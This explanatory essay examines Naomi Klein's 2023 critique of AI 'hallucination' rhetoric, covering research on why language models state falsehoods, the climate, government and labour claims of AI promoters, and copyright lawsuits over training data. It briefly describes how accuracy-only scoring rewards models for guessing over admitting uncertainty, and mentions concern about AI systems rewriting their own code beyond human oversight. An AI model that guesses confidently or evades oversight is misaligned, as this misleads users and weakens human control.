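# Naomi Klein's "AI machines aren't hallucinating, their makers are": the argument and the responses to it

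## What Klein argued, and the dispute over the word "hallucination"

The Guardian published Naomi Klein's opinion essay "AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are" on 8 May 2023. The essay is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content after training on large collections of human work. Klein became known for *No Logo*, a book on corporate branding, and *The Shock Doctrine*, which argues that governments and companies use crises to push through free-market policies. *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* (2023), a blog post about the essay, notes that she is also a professor of climate justice at the University of British Columbia.

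The essay came out a little over five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By then users had learned that a chatbot's fluent answer could contain invented events, court cases or academic references. *ChatGPT* (Emsley, 2023), an editorial in a journal on schizophrenia, cites a finding that, of 115 references ChatGPT supplied for medical articles, 47% did not exist and only 7% were both real and accurate. The field's usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact is "hallucination". Klein applied it instead to the executives who were promising that AI would fix the climate and end drudgery.

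This account of the essay is based on people who discussed and quoted it, mainly Murrell (2023) in *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* and Romero (2023) in *AI's Greatest Lie*, and on Klein's later statements, rather than on the Guardian's own page.

### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing, its training data, in a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it to answer questions usefully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces false statements to both stages. It opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January,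 all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Pretraining explains where such dates come from. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has processed enough text rarely misspells. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern at all, and a model can only reproduce it if the date was in the training data. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Poor sorting therefore implies poor generation, and the paper proves a lower bound:

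error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two correction terms

One correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which pretraining pushes them towards. So, as a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Counting the facts that appear once goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. The result holds even if the training data contain no errors.

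The later stages of training remove many of these mistakes, but others persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy, with 24% of its answers right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

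One remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t; at t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method improved the scores of all four models. They add that hallucination rates have dropped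 substantially since the early models.

### Hallucination, glitch, confabulation

Klein argued that "hallucination" is the wrong sort of word for AI errors, and asked why they aren't called "algorithmic junk" or "glitches" instead. Murrell sums up the objection by calling "hallucination" a "very human and mystical term". Romero quotes Klein's reasoning that when people who promote AI use the vocabulary of psychology to admit its faults, they reinforce the industry's favourite myth, that it is well on the way to building a mind.

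Klein has a good deal of support for her claim that the machines aren't hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues use the word in their title but concede on the first page that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". A model that wrongly gives 15 June as someone's birthday has produced a plausible date rather than perceived something that isn't there.

The suggestion that the industry picked the word to promote itself is weaker. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how researchers use the term, traces it to computer vision in 2000, where it had a positive sense. Programs "hallucinated" when they filled in missing parts of a picture or sharpened a blurred one. By 2017 researchers were using the word for machine translations that read fluently but had nothing to do with the original, which is close to the present meaning. The word was therefore in use long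 before companies were selling chatbots. Klein can still say that companies benefit from what the word suggests, and that is mostly what she claims in the wording Romero quotes.

A reader objected in the Guardian's letters pages that "glitch" is itself an ideological word, and that it misses how these models fabulate. The second objection fits the technical account well, because a glitch is a passing fault in a machine that otherwise works as intended, whereas the invented birthday comes out of the same procedure as a correct one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) calls such errors "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", and OpenAI lists the "mysterious glitch" among common misconceptions. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* relates the errors to the gap-filling on which human memory, perception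 and imagination also depend. One can doubt that comparison and still accept that "glitch" makes the problem sound smaller than it is.

Psychiatrists, who have a professional stake in the word, have offered replacements. Emsley asked ChatGPT for studies linking the thalamus, a brain region, to antipsychotic treatment, and received five references. The first was real but irrelevant, and three of the other four were untraceable. Emsley thought it charitable to call these hallucinations and instead called them "fabrications and falsifications", terms that the US Office of Research Integrity uses for scientific misconduct. Emsley recognises that misconduct normally involves intent to mislead, and allows that "confabulation" would be the better word if no malice is assumed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabrication" more narrowly, for the creation of nonexistent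 sources or data, without implying intent.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the fuller case for "confabulation". In a patient, the word means producing false details without recognising that they are false and without intending to deceive. They argue that, unlike "hallucination", it does not imply consciousness, though they grant that fewer people know it. NIST has adopted "confabulation" as its official term. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports a narrower technical usage, in which confabulations are only those errors that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the same question. This would include Kalai's three birthdays but not a false claim that a model repeats every time because its training data contained it.

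It is unclear whether any of these terms would satisfy Klein. "Confabulation" is as much a clinical word as "hallucination", and Smith and colleagues compare language models with the left hemisphere of a damaged brain. They also hope that better terms will "build trust and drive adoption", which is not the effect Klein wanted. A footnote in the NIST document records the complaint that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" give machines human traits. Other critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for truth. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, relays the reply from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan that a bullshitter is also a kind of person. Osler doubts that one true metaphor exists and would judge each by the dangers it helps people notice, which seems a sensible test. "Error" or "false statement" would meet Klein's objection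 but would not indicate how the error arises.

Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts Klein's point about language and admits to having used words like "hallucination" carelessly. Romero extends the criticism to the name "artificial intelligence", as probably the least accurate label the field could have chosen and a large part of its success. But Romero takes no position on Klein's forecast of what AI will do under capitalism, telling readers that agreement "is up to you". The two claims can reasonably be judged separately, because a reader can accept either Klein's objection to the word "hallucination" or the forecast without accepting the other.

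### The argument, premise by premise

Klein starts with the companies' promises. Murrell lists four claims that Klein treats as the true hallucinations: that AI will solve the climate crisis, that it will help politicians and officials govern wisely, that the public can trust the technology giants "not to break the world", and that it will free people from boring work. Three of these are utopian promises that AI will solve a large social problem. The claim about trust is a promise that the companies will behave well, and the other three depend on it.

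Klein then argues that the problems have lasted because governments did not take the advice they had. *Links #3* (2023), a reading list, quotes her reply to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. As Klein describes Schmidt's logic, climate change remains unsolved because of a "deficit of smarts". She answers that highly qualified people have been telling governments for decades to cut emissions, leave carbon in the ground, and deal with the overconsumption of the rich. Her doubts about AI in government have the same basis, since better advice only helps rulers who are already trying to serve the public.

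Klein's argument relies heavily on this premise, which is less general than it looks. It works best where a remedy is known and powerful interests block it. Where nobody yet knows the remedy, as with many diseases, lack of knowledge is a real obstacle that more intelligence might remove. Climate policy faces both kinds of obstacle. The political will a government needs to replace a coal plant depends partly on the cost of the replacement, which research can change. Klein's reply to Schmidt shows that intelligence is not enough, but not that more of it would be useless.

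Klein next argues that companies are releasing AI into an economic system that, in the words Romero quotes, "is built to maximize the extraction of wealth and profit" from people and nature. She concludes that AI is "much more likely" to become a tool of dispossession than to deliver the promised benefits. For instance, someone who loses a job to an algorithm escapes the drudgery but also loses the wage, without an adequate safety net. Her conclusion is about likelihood, so a few good uses of AI would not refute it.

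Murrell reports Klein's concession that, in a society organised around human welfare and the protection of the planet, AI could help to end poverty, eliminate disease, reverse climate change and give people more meaningful lives. Klein compares the leisure that AI's promoters describe to life in *Star Trek*, and objects that no such society exists. Her argument therefore does not depend on AI being useless. If anything, the more powerful the technology is, the more reason she has to fear that it will dispossess people.

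Klein's last step is to explain why the promises are so popular with the people who make them. She offers "one hypothesis", that they are "powerful and enticing cover stories" for what may prove "the largest and most consequential theft in human history". By theft she means that a few very rich companies are taking the digital record of human knowledge and creative work without consent and enclosing it in products that compete with the people who made it. Whether "theft" is the right word for training on other people's work is a separate legal and moral question.

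The essay's two main images are in tension, because a person who hallucinates believes what they see, while a person who tells a cover story normally knows it is false. If the executives sincerely expect AI to fix the climate, they are deluded but are not concealing anything. If they are concealing something, "hallucination" is too generous a word. The argument is most coherent if "cover story" describes only the effect of the promises, which is to draw attention away from who gains and who loses. Promises can have that effect whether or not the executives believe them.

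### Capability, deployment and motive

The premises need different kinds of evidence. A capability claim is about what AI systems can or cannot do, and a test can settle it. A deployment claim is about how people will use AI, and for whose benefit, under present economic arrangements. It needs a record of who bought the systems, what they did with them and where the money went. A motive claim is about why a speaker says what they say about AI, and the evidence for it lies in conduct, incentives and private documents.

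Klein's essay mostly makes claims about how AI is deployed. She concedes a great deal to the industry about what AI can do, and her account of a cover story is a claim about motive if read as a charge of intent. In later comments published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she focuses more on what the products can do. She says that businesses are not seeing the promised efficiencies and that governments are buying "faulty tech" for fear of being left behind. New models could prove these claims wrong without undermining her 2023 argument.

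Keeping the claims apart also helps readers avoid treating a statement as refuted just because the speaker profits from it. OpenAI, for example, sells language models and gains if customers believe that false answers have a known cause and a practical remedy. That is a good reason to check its account of hallucination. The bound on error rates comes with a proof that any mathematician can follow, and other researchers can put the SimpleQA questions to the same models and count the wrong answers. If the proof is sound and the counts agree, the explanation is right, whatever OpenAI gains from it. A promise about the climate in 2040 is much harder to check, so the speaker's interest is a better reason to doubt it, though still not a disproof.

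## Four promises tested: climate, government, corporate restraint and work

A month after Klein's essay, Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", a long statement of the view she had attacked. Andreessen led the team that built Mosaic, the first popular web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had a financial interest in AI. TIME reports that it backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

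Much of the disagreement between Andreessen and Klein is over whether the world lacks intelligence or the will to use it. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a technologist, summarises Andreessen's essay and quotes its claim that human intelligence "makes a very broad range of life outcomes better". AI adds to intelligence, so on this view it should improve whatever intelligence improves, from medicine to the climate. Klein thinks that governments already have good advice and ignore it.

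### Climate

Andreessen lists climate change among the problems AI will help to solve. Klein had argued a month earlier that the remedies are already known. *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* summarises her as expecting AI to make the crisis worse.

The best case for the promise comes from *AI and climate change* (2025), in which the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, lists existing uses of AI. Satellite monitoring helps oil and gas companies find methane leaks sooner. Software that controls heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of the energy they use, and better routes and driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. If businesses adopted such tools widely, the agency calculates, the world would emit 1,400 million tonnes less CO₂ in 2035. That is about 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes that came from burning fuel in 2024, and it leaves out any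 discoveries AI may bring. These uses count against dismissing AI outright, but Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's own view that the savings are "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

However, data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI models train and run, produce emissions. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reported that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projected that they would use 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and that their emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035. In November, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised the 2030 figure slightly, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that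 this figure is from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, so different policies would change it. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports the matching rise in emissions. Since electricity use doubles over the same period, each unit of electricity would produce about 15% less CO₂ than it does now.

These projections are uncertain because two trends have opposite effects on energy use. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people increasingly use AI to generate video or carry out long tasks autonomously, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than a simple text answer.

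One can set the IEA's two estimates for 2035 against each other:

net emissions = 350 million tonnes − (share of the savings achieved × 1,400 million tonnes)

If the world achieves a quarter of the possible savings, they offset the 350 million tonnes emitted by data centres. If it achieves half, emissions are 350 million tonnes lower on balance, and if it achieves a tenth, they are 210 million tonnes higher. This calculation is unfavourable to AI because it includes emissions from ordinary computing in data centres, and because about half of the 350 million tonnes is already being emitted. If only the growth in data-centre emissions is counted, an eighth of the savings is enough to offset it.

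However, the calculation leaves out economic growth. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save energy equal to 3% of the world's final consumption by 2035, but that faster growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in the same year. The two percentages may have slightly different bases, but on these estimates growth could use up between a third and all of the savings.

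The figure of 1,400 million tonnes is an estimate of what existing tools could do, and the IEA is much less hopeful that they will be installed. It sees "currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and warns that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Energy companies told the agency that their largest obstacle is a lack of digital skills. Self-driving cars could also draw passengers away from public transport. Klein's prediction could therefore come true even if the technology works as advertised.

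The industry's own evidence for climate benefits is thin. Joshi examined such claims in *The AI climate hoax*, a study for a group of environmental organisations. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to the Green Web Foundation's February 2026 announcement, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax*. A claim can be true without an academic citation, and the organisations that paid for the study are campaigners. Joshi also found that most of the benefits come from older, smaller kinds of machine learning, which is more damaging to the industry. If that is right, the world could save much of the 1,400 million tonnes without the new data centres, so it makes little sense to offer the savings as compensation for their emissions.

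Klein made a similar distinction in an interview that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026. She criticized the "arms race" in large generative models, in which companies and countries compete by adding computing power and duplicate each other's work. She said she could see good uses for AI in medical research, making better use of renewable energy and reviving dying languages. She argued that those uses depend on "smaller, more curated, more cared-for data sets", and added that the kind of university research that produces such data was under attack.

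Her main argument in the interview was that AI is helping the fossil fuel industry survive by creating new customers for oil and gas. She describes a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state, including the police and the military. Solar power had become cheaper than gas, and large economies such as India and China were turning to renewables. Donald Trump could repeal climate rules, she says, but he could not create new demand for oil and gas. In Canada, she adds, exporters built liquefied natural gas facilities, but Asian buyers wanted less gas than expected, and there is now talk of data centres that would use it.

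The evidence supports her argument best in the United States. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030. Developers there are also building their own gas plants because grid connections are slow, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% worldwide in 2025. In China, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres, while in the European Union renewables will supply around 70%. Technology companies also signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Enlit, an energy industry publication. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 in 2026.

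The IEA also studied share prices to see what investors expect. It found that AI's demand for power is too small to lift the energy sector as a whole, although turbine makers' fortunes have become more closely tied to AI. "Lifeline" therefore seems fair for part of the American gas business but too strong for fossil fuels worldwide.

Klein goes further and says the world must choose between leaving fossil fuels and building data centres: "We can't do both." Data centres use 3% of the world's electricity, which is too little to force that choice everywhere. Her case is stronger where grid capacity and electrical equipment are scarce, because a transformer that goes to a data centre is not available to a wind farm.

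### Government

Andreessen expects AI to improve government by giving every leader a tireless adviser. He argues that this benefit "may be the most important of all" because leaders' decisions affect so many people, in an essay passage reproduced in *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024). He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders now make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information. Klein objects that advice helps the public only when the ruler wants to serve them.

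Electricity grids are a good test of Andreessen's side, because governments own or regulate most of them and hardly anyone benefits from a blackout. The IEA reports that AI systems monitor transformers and other equipment to prevent failures, and that they help operators carry more power on existing lines, which can postpone building expensive new ones. Better information is clearly useful here. Yet open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and less than half of energy demand falls under any policy to promote the use of AI. A lack of data rules and trained staff is holding governments back, rather than the bad faith Klein has in mind, but better models would not solve those problems either.

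The dismissal of US federal workers in 2025 is closer to what Klein feared. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was pursuing an "AI-first" strategy, according to *How AI is Draining our Real World* (2025), a page on Klein's website about her conversation with the technology writer Paris Marx. Klein said the plan for the workers' jobs, if there was one, seemed to be "to replace them with chatbots". She was inferring a motive, and only a record of what happened to the work afterwards would show whether chatbots took it over and how well they did it.

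Klein and Marx also discussed reports that the Trump administration was using AI to help deport pro-Palestinian students. If the reports are right, the software may have done what officials wanted, and a more accurate system would have served them better. This case shows most clearly that testing how well AI works can't settle a dispute over how it is used.

In her 2026 account of government, Klein calls governments "marks", the victims of a confidence trick, because they buy technology that does not work. She also worries that the police and the military are "gobbling up these technologies". These complaints are in tension, because a surveillance system that fails wastes public money and may lead to false accusations, while one that works gives the state more power over people. Both can happen in different departments, but a critic of any particular purchase has to decide which complaint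 applies. Klein attributes the purchases to politics rather than to the technology, arguing that a contract with Google is easier to accept than a Green New Deal, a public programme to leave fossil fuels and provide work for everyone who wants it.

### Corporate restraint

The third promise is that the public can trust the technology giants "not to break the world". Klein disputes this, citing the companies' record and their lobbying. *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* repeats her examples: Google's scanning of books, Uber's assault on the taxi trade and Facebook's handling of user data. She says each company moved so fast that regulators gave in. *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* quotes her as saying that the top technology companies spent a record $70 million on lobbying Washington in 2022, more than the oil and gas sector, not counting their spending on trade groups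 and think tanks.

Andreessen doesn't really defend this promise. Wladawsky-Berger lists his essay's first recommendation as letting big AI companies build "as fast as they can". Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will win, so restraint would itself be a risk. He relies on competition from start-ups and freely available models to keep the large companies in check. He trusts those companies hardly more than Klein does here, and warns that they may use talk of AI's dangers to obtain a "government-protected cartel".

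Competition has been fierce. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by 75% in 2026, which would take it to around $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. (Klein's lobbying figure is less than 0.02% of the 2025 sum, so lobbying is cheap for companies of this size.) The IEA adds that data centres have become too expensive for companies to pay for themselves. They need outside investors, who want a return, and that makes it harder for any one company to slow down.

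Even so, some companies have held back. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Mythos in April 2026 because its leaders worried about the model's ability to hack computer systems. For a time, it gave access only to selected corporations, which were to develop defences and share them. In June, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown in development, in case AI systems began to rewrite their own code beyond human oversight.

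This is evidence of conduct, which is stronger than a promise because a company that delays a product gives up sales and lets rivals catch up. *Dispatches* still calls the pause proposal a "throwaway response" to a looming disaster. It also doubts whether Anthropic chose the right companies to trust. Anthropic, a private firm, decided who would get a powerful tool first, and it chose some of the richest companies in the world, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Klein had accused all three in 2023 of seizing human knowledge.

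The June proposal also supports part of Klein's case. A company that asks for a mechanism to monitor and enforce a pause is conceding that competing companies cannot rely on goodwill to stop in time. Klein argued something close to this, although she would put less faith in an optional scheme.

For now, physical shortages may be slowing the industry more than promises are. The IEA says bottlenecks in chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made the fastest growth scenarios less likely, despite the boom in investment. It also reports local opposition to data centres. Klein puts her hopes in this resistance, in places such as Memphis and the drier parts of Spain, and calls it the "most unifying struggle" she has seen.

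### Work

On work, Klein and Andreessen are partly addressing different claims. Klein was answering people who said that AI would do the boring jobs and leave everyone free to follow their passions. Andreessen promises more work at better pay. Shin (2023), in *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly …’*, explains Andreessen's argument that AI lets firms produce more with less labour, so prices fall. People then spend what they save on other things, and new industries grow to meet the demand and hire the workers who lost their jobs. If AI takes over the new jobs too, the cycle repeats in "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

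Andreessen's firm updated this case three years later. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, George (2026) samples recent research and concludes that AI has had almost no net effect on employment so far, although some work has moved between jobs and tasks. George writes as an investor but reports the main exception. Researchers at Stanford University, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the US Census Bureau found, to varying degrees, that entry-level jobs have become harder to find in occupations highly exposed to AI but have increased where AI assists the worker. George suggests that the ordinary hiring cycle may explain part of the decline, and adds that building data centres has created many jobs in the skilled trades.

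This evidence is about deployment, and it counts against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. It is weaker evidence against Klein's argument, because she is concerned with what happens to the people who lose their jobs, and they can do badly even while total employment holds steady.

George's example of travel agents shows how hard it is to tell what happens to displaced workers. Travel agencies in the United States employ about half as many people as in 2000, and George is almost certain that technology is the cause. Weekly pay at the agencies rose from 87% of the average to 99%. George concludes that the former agents found jobs elsewhere, because the share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000. But that share would be the same if many of them had retired early or taken worse jobs while other people filled the good ones. The rise in pay is also ambiguous,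 because average pay goes up when the lowest-paid staff leave, even if nobody gets a raise. To know how the former agents fared, researchers would have to follow them individually.

George finds above-average wage growth in occupations exposed to AI, especially in computer systems design, but concedes that the gains "may be somewhat narrow for now". The IEA sees early signs of higher productivity in some sectors. Its modelling with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that the resulting growth will be concentrated in knowledge-intensive services and in high-income countries, particularly the United States. Poorer countries also gain, but the projected growth falls short of the prosperity "across the planet" that Andreessen promised.

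George effectively gives up the promise of shorter hours. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week. George cites the failure of that prediction as evidence that people always find new work, and expects the same with AI. This is a reasonable defence of Andreessen's forecast about jobs, but it contradicts the promoters who told people to expect a life of leisure. AI might still remove dull tasks from the working day, as George expects, but whether workers get any of that time back depends more on employers, unions and labour law than on what the models can do.

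George accepts that there will be "painful transitions" and recommends retraining, which the firm says it supports. Retraining may help displaced workers find new jobs, but it does not pay their rent in the meantime. Klein objected that people who lose their work to AI lack an adequate safety net, and a forecast of more jobs later does not provide one.

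## Is training AI on human work theft?

Klein's charge of theft is about how companies obtained their training data, so it could be true even if the companies kept all four promises. The charge has three parts, consent, enclosure and competition, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Critics use "theft" to mean several different wrongs. One is copyright infringement, which is copying that breaks the law. Another is unfair appropriation, which is broader because a company can obey the law and still exploit people who would never have agreed to the bargain. A third is enclosure, named after the fencing of common land in England, where villagers lost the use of fields they had never individually owned.

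A court can decide only whether a company infringed copyright, so OpenAI's use of other people's writing may have been unfair even if the company wins its cases. If it loses, the money will go to copyright owners rather than to the public.

### Taking without consent

AI companies say they did not need permission to use writers' work, and they don't claim that most writers gave it. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) summarises their argument that AI systems study existing material to learn how to create new content.

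The word "theft" is hard to apply here because copying, unlike stealing, leaves the owner with the original. A novelist whose book is copied still has the book and can still sell it. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records, when it refused to treat infringing copies as stolen goods.

Calling the copying theft assumes that AI companies owed writers something, which is the point in dispute. Klein's defenders can answer that "wage theft" is a familiar phrase for withholding pay, but an employer who withholds pay has broken an agreement.

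One reason to think AI companies owed writers nothing is that people normally owe nothing extra for learning from what they read. A novelist who has read a thousand thrillers owes their authors only the price of the books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup reasoned similarly in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors whose books Anthropic had copied. He compared their complaint to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well because they might later write competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children to write doesn't create a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works.

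Alsup's comparison is fair for any one book, because a model usually takes very little from it. Chhabria was thinking of the total effect, and scale can change whether a practice is acceptable. Few people mind a police officer looking at passers-by, but many object to a camera network that recognises every face. The comparison with pupils also assumes that the reader bought or borrowed the book, whereas Anthropic had downloaded many of its copies from pirate sites.

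### Enclosure in private products

The comparison with the enclosure of common land is loose, because villagers lost their fields, while readers still have the books, pictures and articles they had before. Companies have restricted access to the trained model, which most customers can reach only through the company's own service. The better complaint is that the people whose work went into the model have no share in it and no say over its use.

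Open-weight models complicate the charge of enclosure, because their developers publish the numerical parameters that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, released its Llama models this way. It took the plaintiffs' work without consent, but it enclosed the result much less than a company that keeps its model private. Some enclosure remains, since developers usually keep the training data secret, the largest models need expensive machines, and a company can stop publishing new versions at any time.

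A critic who objects mainly to enclosure should prefer open weights. But open weights may make matters worse for writers who never consented to the use of their work, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Klein's complaint that AI companies stole human work is also in tension with her complaint that they enclosed a commons, because theft requires an owner and a commons belongs to everybody. If the record of human knowledge is a commons, a publisher that charges for access is enclosing it too. One can hold that writers have a claim on their own books and the public has a claim on the culture as a whole, but satisfying one claim may do nothing for the other.

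### Competition and fair use

In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original; the nature of the original work; how much of it the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

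The effect on the market is closest to Klein's complaint about competition. Competing is not a legal wrong in itself, since every new novel competes with older ones, but three theories describe how AI might harm the market in other ways. A model might reproduce so much of a book that readers no longer buy it, or free copying might destroy a market in which AI companies would have paid for licences. The third and most disputed theory is market dilution, in which a model floods the market with new works that do not copy any particular author but reduce everyone's sales.

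Dilution is almost exactly what Klein fears. Chhabria thought it would often defeat a fair use defence, but ruled for Meta because the authors had not offered adequate evidence of it. The US Copyright Office also accepted the theory in its May 2025 report. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) reports the Office's general conclusion that some training may be fair use and some may not, and notes that the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* depended on the facts of each case.

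The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of them to train a search engine for lawyers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross's fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judges calling Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, but it used them to build a rival to Westlaw.

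The trial judge had gone further and counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it did not matter to the judge whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. This reasoning is partly circular, because AI companies probably won't pay for licences unless the courts require them.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, thinks the decision threatens companies such as OpenAI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The case also differs in that Ross copied from the company it hoped to replace, whereas a chatbot trained on a vast number of novels does not replace any particular one. However,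 a chatbot that answers questions about the news after training on newspapers is closer to Ross.

That makes *New York Times v. OpenAI* the more important test. As of 2 November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US Justice Department, which intervened on OpenAI's side in September, called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" because it counts harm from works that infringe nobody's copyright (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, a commentary by the copyright scholar Sag (2026), finds the department mostly right. Its central argument is that judges should consider training separately from any infringing text that a model later produces.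 The news organisations replied that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

*U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department also argued that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. This is a weak answer to Klein. The national interest might justify using work without asking each owner, but the owners should still be paid, as they are when a government takes land for a railway.

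Williams wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (5 November 2026) that US courts had not yet settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

European law differs, and it matters where a model was trained. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stability's image model was not itself an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only on narrow trademark points. A developer might therefore escape a country's copyright law by training elsewhere. Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act is meant to close that gap. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU is supposed to respect EU copyright rules, including owners' right to opt out of data mining, wherever it trained the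 model. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) presents the recital as a direct answer to the American position.

### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* divided Anthropic's conduct in two. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains, training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than go to trial over the downloads. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 eligible works:

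$1,500 million ÷ 482,460 works ≈ $3,109 per work

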